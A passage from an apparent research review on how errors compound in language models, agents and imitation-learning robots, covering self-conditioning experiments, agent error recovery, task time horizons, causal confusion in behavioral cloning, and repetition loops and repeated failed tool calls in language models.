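Later experiments test whether a model can keep doing a simple task correctly, which is easier to score than the quality of an article. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and gives the new total without writing out any reasoning.

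Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to explain this, far above the rate on the first turn. The error rate rose as the task went on, so LeCun's formula pᵗ, which keeps p fixed, overestimated accuracy here.

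The rise could have two causes. Models often do worse with longer contexts, whatever the contexts contain. The model's earlier mistakes could also make new ones more likely. In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and accumulates mistakes at the same time, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier wrong answers by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the context must be responsible for that drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and the wrong answers must be responsible for this further drop because the length stayed the same. They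 call the effect of the wrong answers self-conditioning.

Because the experimenters chose the errors, the result can't be due to some runs being harder than others and having more mistakes both early and late. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, a kind of compounding that Ross and Bagnell's theorem allows and LeCun's formula leaves out.

Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a context, and that the most likely continuation of many wrong sums is another wrong sum. This is plausible, but they tested only post-trained models, so they didn't show that the tendency comes from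 pretraining. They also contrast the models with people, who usually improve with practice, but they had no human participants.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect in longer answers. The experiment varied how much of a model's earlier text was correct, and more errors in that text led to more errors later. Longer earlier text also led to more errors, even when the proportion that was correct stayed the same. The correctness of the earlier text as a whole had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten items, so the models weren't just copying recent mistakes.

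### Do reasoning models escape?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, or thinking models, to write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the context toward getting the task right. Or the models may be working out each turn afresh, because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they read didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model doesn't need those answers for this task, because all the words it has to add up are still in the conversation.

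The second explanation has some direct support, since non-thinking models also kept going for longer when the experimenters left only the most recent turns in the context. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't stop them from self-conditioning. But this result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context.

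Telling the models to first check the previous total had mixed results. This helped the Gemma models in early turns, until the extra text filled up the context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5, a thinking model from 2025, could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If each addition carried the same risk, that accuracy would imply an uncorrected error rate of about 0.01% per number.

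*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are less robust to earlier mistakes when those mistakes are on the same problem. The study gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before writing a new one. Most of the open-weight models, whose parameters are public, lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On 13 problems from one 2025 contest, a single wrong solution reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall on another contest, so the effect on the strongest models tested was small and uneven.

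Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. To look for the reason, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution has a tree structure, so they could count the changes needed to turn one into another. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong solution in the context than solutions written from scratch were.

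This is compatible with the Qwen3 result. The earlier answers in the running-sum task are bare numbers that a thinking model can ignore, while a wrong solution to the same problem contains a whole line of reasoning, which the instructions direct the model to study. The wrong solutions also came from a fixed group of models, so most of the experiment measures sensitivity to mistakes in general rather than to a model's own. In one test, however, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy fell from round to round. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts raised accuracy.

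Earlier mistakes in a conversation can make a model fail even on problems that it usually gets right. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between accuracy on a problem with mistakes and without them was 0.30 after two mistakes. After ten, it was about zero, so the model's usual accuracy on a problem no longer predicted its accuracy following mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, the correlation after two mistakes was 0.73.

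One remedy is to have the model handle each step of a task separately. *LEAD* (2026) shows that this makes models more reliable on long puzzles than shortening the context does. But a model that works on each step in complete isolation cannot detect an earlier mistake, so the paper's method keeps some nearby context and looks a few steps ahead.

### Mistakes that persist without multiplying

A single mistake can also spoil everything after it without making new mistakes more likely. This happens in Kääriäinen's example of a learner that runs on its own outputs, and it can happen in a language model.

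Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers stayed in the context. Scoring these parts separately over 20 runs gave three different results:

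- The counter was right in all 8,000 steps.
- Copying and adding went wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout, although the data don't rule out a modest rise.
- The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Something other than self-conditioning caused at least part of the rise in duplicate errors. The longest gaps between a code and its repetition could occur only late in the ledger, and false alarms became more common once the model had processed many codes. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, though this check relies on only five late errors in each of two sets of runs.

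The previously perfect counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. In another experiment, he raised one of the model's counter values by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value, adding 1 correctly each time. When every later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

A counter that is always 10 too high after one slip has perfect turn accuracy from then on, as Sinha and colleagues define it, because each update is correct, but the run fails on task accuracy. A drop in task accuracy alone therefore doesn't show self-conditioning. Serval's counter also kept working where the running sum failed, most likely because adding 1 just continues a simple pattern. His results come from one small model and one artificial task.

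### Agents often recover

An agent that operates a computer gets new information after each action. If it types a city into the wrong box, the next screenshot shows the mistake. This feedback makes recovery easier than in plain text, but the agent's mistakes can have lasting effects on files or web pages.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by searching failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They counted cases in which earlier mistakes led to repeated ones, including agents that kept trying the same failed action. They estimate that such cases account for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. These are rough judgments, and unlike the running-sum experiment, this analysis didn't control the errors in the history. It also covers only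 failed runs, so it can't show how often agents make mistakes and still succeed.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene*, studied 1,259 successful and failed runs of agents that browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took at most two steps, and half of those on web tasks took at most three, but the longest recovery took 78.

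These agents repaired about half of their errors, contrary to LeCun's assumption that errors are never repaired. The 678 unrepaired errors still matter a great deal, since they amount to about one for every two runs.

In successful runs, the agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors, compared with 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Recovering from only some of the errors was no help, however:

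| Errors that the agent recovered from | Share of runs that completed the task |
| --- | --- |
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

These figures don't prove that recovery causes success, because easy tasks probably make both more likely. Runs with partial recovery also contain at least two errors by definition, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

Newer models recovered from errors more often. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The recovery rate on web tasks was lower, at 32.8%, but a different agent performed those tasks, so the type of task may not be the reason.

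Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses the solution it found the first time. But an agent that fixed an error once may simply be good at fixing that type, so the comparison doesn't show that the first recovery helped with later ones. The result seems at first to be the opposite of self-conditioning, but the agent's history contained a mistake followed by its correction, whereas the mistakes in the running-sum task were never corrected. If models tend to continue the pattern in their context, a history of corrections could make further corrections more likely. Nobody has tested this by putting corrected and uncorrected mistakes into otherwise identical histories.

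### How long a task can models complete?

The length of the tasks that models complete is another check on the no-repair assumption. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

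This horizon has grown quickly. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours on software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the second figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

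METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the update, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

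Suppose a model has the same risk of making a mistake it never repairs in each hour of a task, where hours measure how long the work would take a person. To have a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, the model would need a risk of only about 1.7% per hour. An agent may take hundreds of actions during such a task, so either its mistakes are very rare or it repairs nearly all the serious ones. The time horizon doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only success at the task, and a model can succeed while working quite differently from a person.

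The assumption of a constant risk doesn't fit METR's data well either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and let the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth shape. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. If each extra minute added the same risk, difficulty would have risen steadily over that range. Difficulty did rise beyond 30 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger improvement than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

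## What is causal confusion, and how can more information make an imitator worse?

Errors can compound only after an imitator makes its first one. One cause of that first error is that the imitator has learned to predict the recorded actions very well by relying on the wrong parts of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

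Two identical networks learn from the same video of a person driving. Model A's video shows the windshield and the dashboard, while model B's has the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but on the road only model B brakes for pedestrians. Model A has learned to brake when a dashboard light is on, and that light comes on only if the car is already braking.

The problem is hard to detect from the recordings because the wrong rule fits them almost perfectly. Suppose a pedestrian is in the way on 20 consecutive frames out of every 100, the driver brakes on exactly those frames, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on only two of every 100 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. It is therefore 98% accurate on the recording, but a car that starts with the light off and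 follows this rule never brakes.

### Causes and nuisance variables

A driver's action depends on some of the things in view, such as the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call everything else a nuisance variable. The light is a nuisance variable, but it still predicts braking because the previous moment influences both. When the driver brakes for the pedestrian, the light turns on, and a moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver brakes again. The previous situation and action are therefore a confounder.

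This link holds in every recording of the person driving, including the held-out recordings used to test the network. It fails when the imitator drives, because the light then depends on the imitator's actions. As with the barometer, model A has learned P(brake | light on) instead of P(brake | do(light on)). If a passenger switched the light on by hand, the driver wouldn't brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets all such interventional probabilities right must have identified the true causes of the demonstrator's actions.

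### Better predictions, worse performance

To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar (a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without this information.

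All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Networks that weren't given the previous action as an input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

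An action printed on the screen is artificial, but a car's past positions are a natural thing to give a driving program. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on 2.5 million frames of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the demonstrator. They tested the networks in eight new places, and the game's driver intervened whenever the car got stuck for 30 seconds. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results for two networks that saw the road from above, one of which also received the car's past positions:

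| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions per 100 meters | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here is an average negative log-probability. With natural logarithms, the network with history typically gave the demonstrator's action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the network without history. But the network with history drove only a little over half as far between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with history), so the exact ratio is uncertain.

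History did harm even though Wang and colleagues had disturbed the demonstrator's steering every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries.

A car's current speed can mislead an imitator in the same way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem", in which low speed is correlated with not accelerating in the recordings. As a result, the imitator stops too often and has trouble starting again.

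### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) write in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the nuisance variable in many of these cases is the previous action. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. Copying the driver's previous action gives the wrong answer only once, when the light changes. But when the imitator drives, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking and never sets off.

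Copying the previous action works as a shortcut when the input reveals that action and successive actions are strongly correlated. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to reveal it, since they show how the car moved.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, so that a second observation would be useful, and then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's. In Hopper, the mean squared error of these predictions was eight times lower for the imitator. More predictable imitators also tended to earn lower rewards, but this alone doesn't prove that copying caused the lower rewards, because a robot that has fallen over and stopped moving is also very predictable.

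Their remedy provides stronger evidence. A second network, the adversary, learns to reconstruct the previous action from the next action and the imitator's internal summary of its input. Training the imitator to make this reconstruction fail removes information about the previous action from the summary, except what helps to predict the next one. In Hopper, this increased the imitator's squared error in predicting the demonstrator's actions about tenfold, but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the summary raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780.

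In five of the six tasks, the plain imitator did better with two observations than with one, because a single observation didn't show how fast the robot was moving. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the imitator's reward rose from −38 to 820. The extra information also did some harm, which shows in the remaining gap between the imitator's reward and the demonstrator's 1,336.

### Can the learner find the true causes?

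Recordings alone may not show which inputs cause an action. Standard methods of causal discovery would test whether an input helps predict the next action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues ran this test on MountainCar, where the inputs were the car's position, its speed and the previous action, which they had added.

Each input on its own carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action. Once the previous situation and action were known, each added less than 0.03 bits, so by this test none of them would count as a cause. The test fails because the previous position, speed and action exactly determine the car's current position and speed. The strength of the correlation doesn't identify the causes either, because the nuisance variable carried more information than one of the two real causes.

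De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. Their method has two stages:

1. One network learns a policy for every possible set of causes. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets. During training, the software repeatedly picks a set at random, replaces all other inputs with zeros, and tells the network which inputs it kept.
2. The learner acts using different sets, and the software works out which set is best. It can ask the demonstrator about the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, or it can simply compare the total reward that each policy earns.

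Trying all 2ⁿ sets would take too long, so the software estimates a separate score for each input from the results of the sets it has tried. On MountainCar and Hopper, comparing rewards identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator also worked, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Of the two methods, only comparing rewards helped on the Atari games.

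The method requires each input to be either a cause or a nuisance variable. A camera image isn't divided that way, so another network first has to separate it into distinct factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward fell from −140 to −165 for the version that queries the demonstrator, and from −137 to −145 for the version that compares rewards. The version that uses rewards also goes beyond imitation, because it needs a measure of success that the recordings don't contain.

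### Is the problem causation or data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that history can hurt but dispute the explanation. They attribute the harm to covariate shift, where the learner encounters a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. Feedback makes the shift worse. If a car brakes once by mistake, "brake" becomes the previous action in its next input, so it brakes again.

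Their main objection is that nothing relevant was hidden in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. If the learner sees everything the demonstrator's choice depends on, then P(action | situation) equals P(action | do(situation)), so there is no confounding to correct. This is compatible with the brake-light example, because "situation" means the whole input and not the light alone.

In the invented recording above, the light and the pedestrian predict different actions in two frames out of 100, and both times the driver takes the action that the pedestrian predicts. A learner that can recognize pedestrians therefore gets 100% of the frames right using the pedestrian alone, but only 98% using the light. With enough such frames, behavioral cloning should find the right rule without any experiments.

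Too little data can prevent this, because it may contain hardly any of the informative frames. Misspecification can also prevent it. If the network can recognize pedestrians only 90% of the time, it makes fewer errors on the recordings by following the light, and more recordings won't change that.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the table, T is the horizon, ε is the error rate and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss, as in Ross and colleagues' bounds. C limits how much more often the learner encounters any situation than the demonstrator does.

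| Regime | Can the model represent the demonstrator? | Do the recordings cover the learner's situations? | Extra cost of behavioral cloning | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required in their analysis | Approaches zero | More data and a flexible enough model |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most TCuε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε | Asking the demonstrator |

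With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 as before, the limit is 10 in the hard regime but 0.5 in the Goldilocks regime if C = 5 and u = 1. In the Goldilocks regime, running the learner in a simulator reveals which situations it gets into, and training can then give more weight to recordings of those situations. Spencer and colleagues prove that this can lower the limit to about Tuε without asking the demonstrator anything new.

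They couldn't show an advantage for this method on the standard benchmarks because plain behavioral cloning already did well. With 25 demonstrations on MountainCar, adding the previous action did no harm. The average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it. De Haan and colleagues had found that it clearly hurt performance on the same task. Spencer and colleagues attribute such differences to their own stronger optimization and different networks.

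The results were less clear on two harder tasks. Adding the previous action lowered the average reward from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, a four-legged one. Rewards varied so much that neither drop is certain.

Spencer and colleagues concede that an unobserved confounder would make behavioral cloning fail even with unlimited data. The disagreement is about cases in which the learner can see all the causes. In those cases, they argue, more data should solve the problem if the model can represent the demonstrator, which a larger model should be more likely to do. In the hard regime, more recordings of the same kind don't help.

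If De Haan and colleagues are right, a lower prediction error doesn't show that a learner has found the causes of the expert's actions, whether the improvement came from a larger model or more data. They make no specific prediction about larger models. Their results don't rule out that the failures came from too little data, since some of their confounded imitators caught up when they had many more demonstrations.

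### Do newer robots still have the problem?

Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of movements. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that these policies' actions depend too little on their earlier ones. This is the opposite of the copycat problem seen in older policies, which output a single best guess and repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did.

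Diffusion policies still did worse with history. On three of four real-robot tasks that required memory, policies with history almost never succeeded, while those without it succeeded 15% of the time on average across all four. Training the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones raised the average to 70%. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had improved their imitators by removing information about the past action, so copying past actions can't be the only reason history does harm.

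A more general explanation is that demonstrations cover only a tiny share of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with length. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this from four other real-robot tasks, where adding history lowered the average success rate from 14.4% to 12.8%. A robot that had to move two handfuls of marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion with nothing in its gripper.

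In one simulation, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and Mark and colleagues trained its network to output how many buttons it had pressed so far, which is exactly what the robot needs to remember. The training made these counts more accurate on held-out demonstrations. On the robot's own attempts, however, it reduced their accuracy from 86% to 18% and the robot's success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count from cues that were reliable only in the demonstrations.

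*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) still found causal confusion in simulated driving and in Atari games that displayed the previous action. The researchers recorded where people looked while playing or driving, and trained the imitator's network to respond most strongly to those parts of the image. This improved on behavioral cloning by about 2.8 times as much as the next best method did in the Atari games, and 1.8 times as much in driving. The extra information helped here because a person's gaze indicates what influenced their action. The method assumes that people don't look at nuisance variables, which the researchers admit isn't always true.

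Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of the data explanation. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained almost 200 policies with different history lengths and amounts of data. Longer histories did no harm in a simple lifting task. In two harder tasks, they lowered the success rate when the policy had half the usual number of demonstrations, but the drop shrank as demonstrations were added. In one of these tasks, fitting a square nut over a peg, the drop was no longer statistically significant with 200 demonstrations.

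With only 50 demonstrations of the nut task, policies with longer histories had lower error on held-out recordings but succeeded less often, the same pattern as in Pong. This comparison used one training run per policy. One common network design, similar to the one Torne and colleagues used, often failed with long histories where other designs succeeded, which may explain part of the harm they reported.

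These results mostly favor Spencer and colleagues' explanation, at least for tasks in which the recordings contain the information that the demonstrator used. However, Mark and colleagues found that more data did not always help on a mug-swapping task. The first additional demonstrations made the policy with history worse, and only a larger number brought it level with their own method, which shows the policy a few key moments from the past.

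Language models learn from far more data than these robots. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the models should rarely copy their own earlier choices where the text contains the reasons for the writer's next word. They could still do so where those reasons are rare in the training data, too hard for the models to use, or missing from the text.

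## Do language models copy their own earlier actions?

A model that learns to drive by imitation has to infer the driver's previous action from camera frames, but a language model's input always includes its own earlier words. Copying them is often correct because writers reuse names, terms and whole phrases, so repetition alone doesn't make a model a copycat. A model is more likely to be one if it repeats itself more than its demonstrator does, or keeps repeating itself when the context contains a clear reason to stop.

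### Repetition loops

The oldest evidence is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same text over and over. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2019 by showing that text becomes bland and repetitive if the software keeps choosing the most probable words. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely the model is to write it again. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan found the same effect in models that use tools.

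Language models probably copy using induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that looks up information at earlier positions in the text. If a document mentions "Dana Bergmann" and later contains "Dana" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Dana", looks at the word after it, and raises the probability of "Bergmann". This is useful in ordinary text, but when a model is repeating itself in a loop, each word has many earlier copies followed by the same word, which probably makes the loop harder to leave.

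Induction heads explain how a model can copy, but not why it copies when it shouldn't. Researchers have also found heads that suppress copying, so whether a model copies depends on the balance between the two kinds of heads.

### Why do reasoning models loop?

Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same passage of about 30 words at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

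OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference in robots, whose actions were easier to predict from their previous actions than those of the demonstrator they imitated.

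However, Pipis and colleagues show that a model can repeat itself for reasons other than copying. One reason is that when the right action is hard to identify, the model divides probability among the candidates, so an easier action can become the most probable. They trained a small transformer on walks through a graph that moved toward a goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At a junction with five exits, a model that can't tell which exit is right gives each one a probability of about 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Returning to the start has a probability of 0.3, so a model that always takes the most probable action goes back to the start each time it reaches the junction.

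Another reason is that a model's small errors tend to persist. In a second experiment, the training walks chose among the five exits at random, so there was nothing hard to learn. The trained model still slightly preferred some exits, and its favorite stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The model could see which exit it had taken before, but copying that exit would not explain why its second choice, which it never took, also stayed the same 60% of the time. When the training walks favored exits not yet tried, the loops disappeared and accuracy rose from 44% to 100%.

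Self-reinforcement was clearest when one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop. These examples hardly affected the model at first, but once it had begun to loop, the probability of continuing rose toward 1. This is good prediction, even though it looks like copycat behavior, because in this training data a text that has already looped several times almost certainly comes from one of the endless examples.

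*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Loops of digits were about as common in the base version of Qwen3-8B (20.6%) as in the reasoning version (18.9%), but loops of whole statements occurred in 1.7% of the base model's answers and 10.4% of the reasoning model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two commercial models from 2025, looped in about 5% of their answers with thinking turned on, nearly always in digits. Neither looped on ordinary contest problems.

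Pretraining therefore doesn't seem to be the direct source of the statement loops. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the loops come from the reasoning examples used in post-training, which often restate facts and go back to earlier steps.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

A failed action is a better test of copying because the context contains a reason to do something else. When an agent's tool call fails, the software normally adds the call and the error message to the context and lets the model continue. Gumaan asked whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. He tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list.

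His measure, the corrective gain, compares the log-probability of the failed call before and after the failure:

G = log P(call | context before the attempt) − log P(call | context with the call and its error message).

A positive gain means that the record discourages the model from repeating the call. To find out what drives the gain, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't report success or failure. This splits the change into two parts:

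- The copying part is the change in log-probability when the call and the neutral acknowledgement join the context.
- The meaning part is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral acknowledgement.

The copying part and the meaning part add up to −G, where G is the corrective gain. For example, suppose the log-probability of the call is −20 before the attempt, −6 after a neutral acknowledgement and −3 after an error message. The copying part is then 14 (the rise from −20 to −6), the meaning part is 3 (the rise from −6 to −3), and G is −17.

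These figures are close to the real averages. The gain was negative for all six models, with a mean of −17.4, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, including the correct one, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. An exact repetition was the most probable continuation in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

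In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the effect per token was about the same size. The part due to meaning was slightly negative, so the error messages discouraged repetition, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

Gumaan then changed how the software recorded the failure:

| Change to the record | Change in log-probability of repeating the call |
| --- | --- |
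| A longer error message with a hint | −0.20 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| An instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| An error message that quotes the call | +0.71 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| The same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | −13.22 |

The last row is an average over all six models, and the other rows are averages over two. Replacing the call with a description removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the wording of the description wasn't responsible.

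#### What happens when the model chooses its own actions?

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, always choosing the most probable token. With the standard record, 31% of its failed calls were exact repetitions of earlier failed calls. Replacing the call with a description lowered this to 16%, although the difference could be due to chance with so few tasks. Blocking the exact text of failed calls lowered it to 8%. In one run with blocking, the model repeated a faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

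Deleting the entire failed attempt raised the repetition rate to 80%. The model then had the same context as before the attempt and made the same choice, so these repetitions did not come from copying.

This result limits what we can conclude from the corrective gain. In the main test, Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, and none of the six models would have written those calls as its first choice. When the model acted freely, the failed call was its own first choice, and it repeated itself much less with a record of the failure than without one. The record therefore helped, though the copied text probably makes it less helpful than it could be.

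Neither the description nor the blocking improved task success. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised success from 42% to 58% without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

#### Is this causal confusion?

Gumaan's main test resembles de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example. A writer with a fixed goal often does similar things twice in a row, so the first action predicts the second without causing it. Gumaan inserted a call that the model hadn't chosen, in effect intervening on the previous action, and this made the models more likely to act the same way.

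The experiment doesn't compare the models with human demonstrators. An unusual string of text is extremely unlikely to appear in a document, but once it has appeared, it is much more likely to appear again. People also retype commands that have failed. A model that imitated human text perfectly could therefore still have a negative corrective gain. Repeating failed calls would be a mistake only if the model did it more often than people do. All six models were also instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tendency comes from pretraining.

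### Do larger models copy less?

In each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model had a less negative gain. The improvement came from the copying part, with no sign that larger models made better use of the error message. A line fitted through the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves this point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast.

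Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested copying in larger models with a game in which the model sees a history of earlier choices and rewards, then chooses among ten buttons, each with a different average reward. The experimenters filled the history with random choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The version with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time, and mostly chose the button with the best reward so far.

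Schmied and colleagues compare the smaller model's behavior to the copycat problem and suggest that supervised pretraining causes it. But pretraining can't be a sufficient cause, because the larger model went through it too. The result better fits Spencer and colleagues' view that a model relies less on its previous action when it can use the real reasons for choosing the next one.

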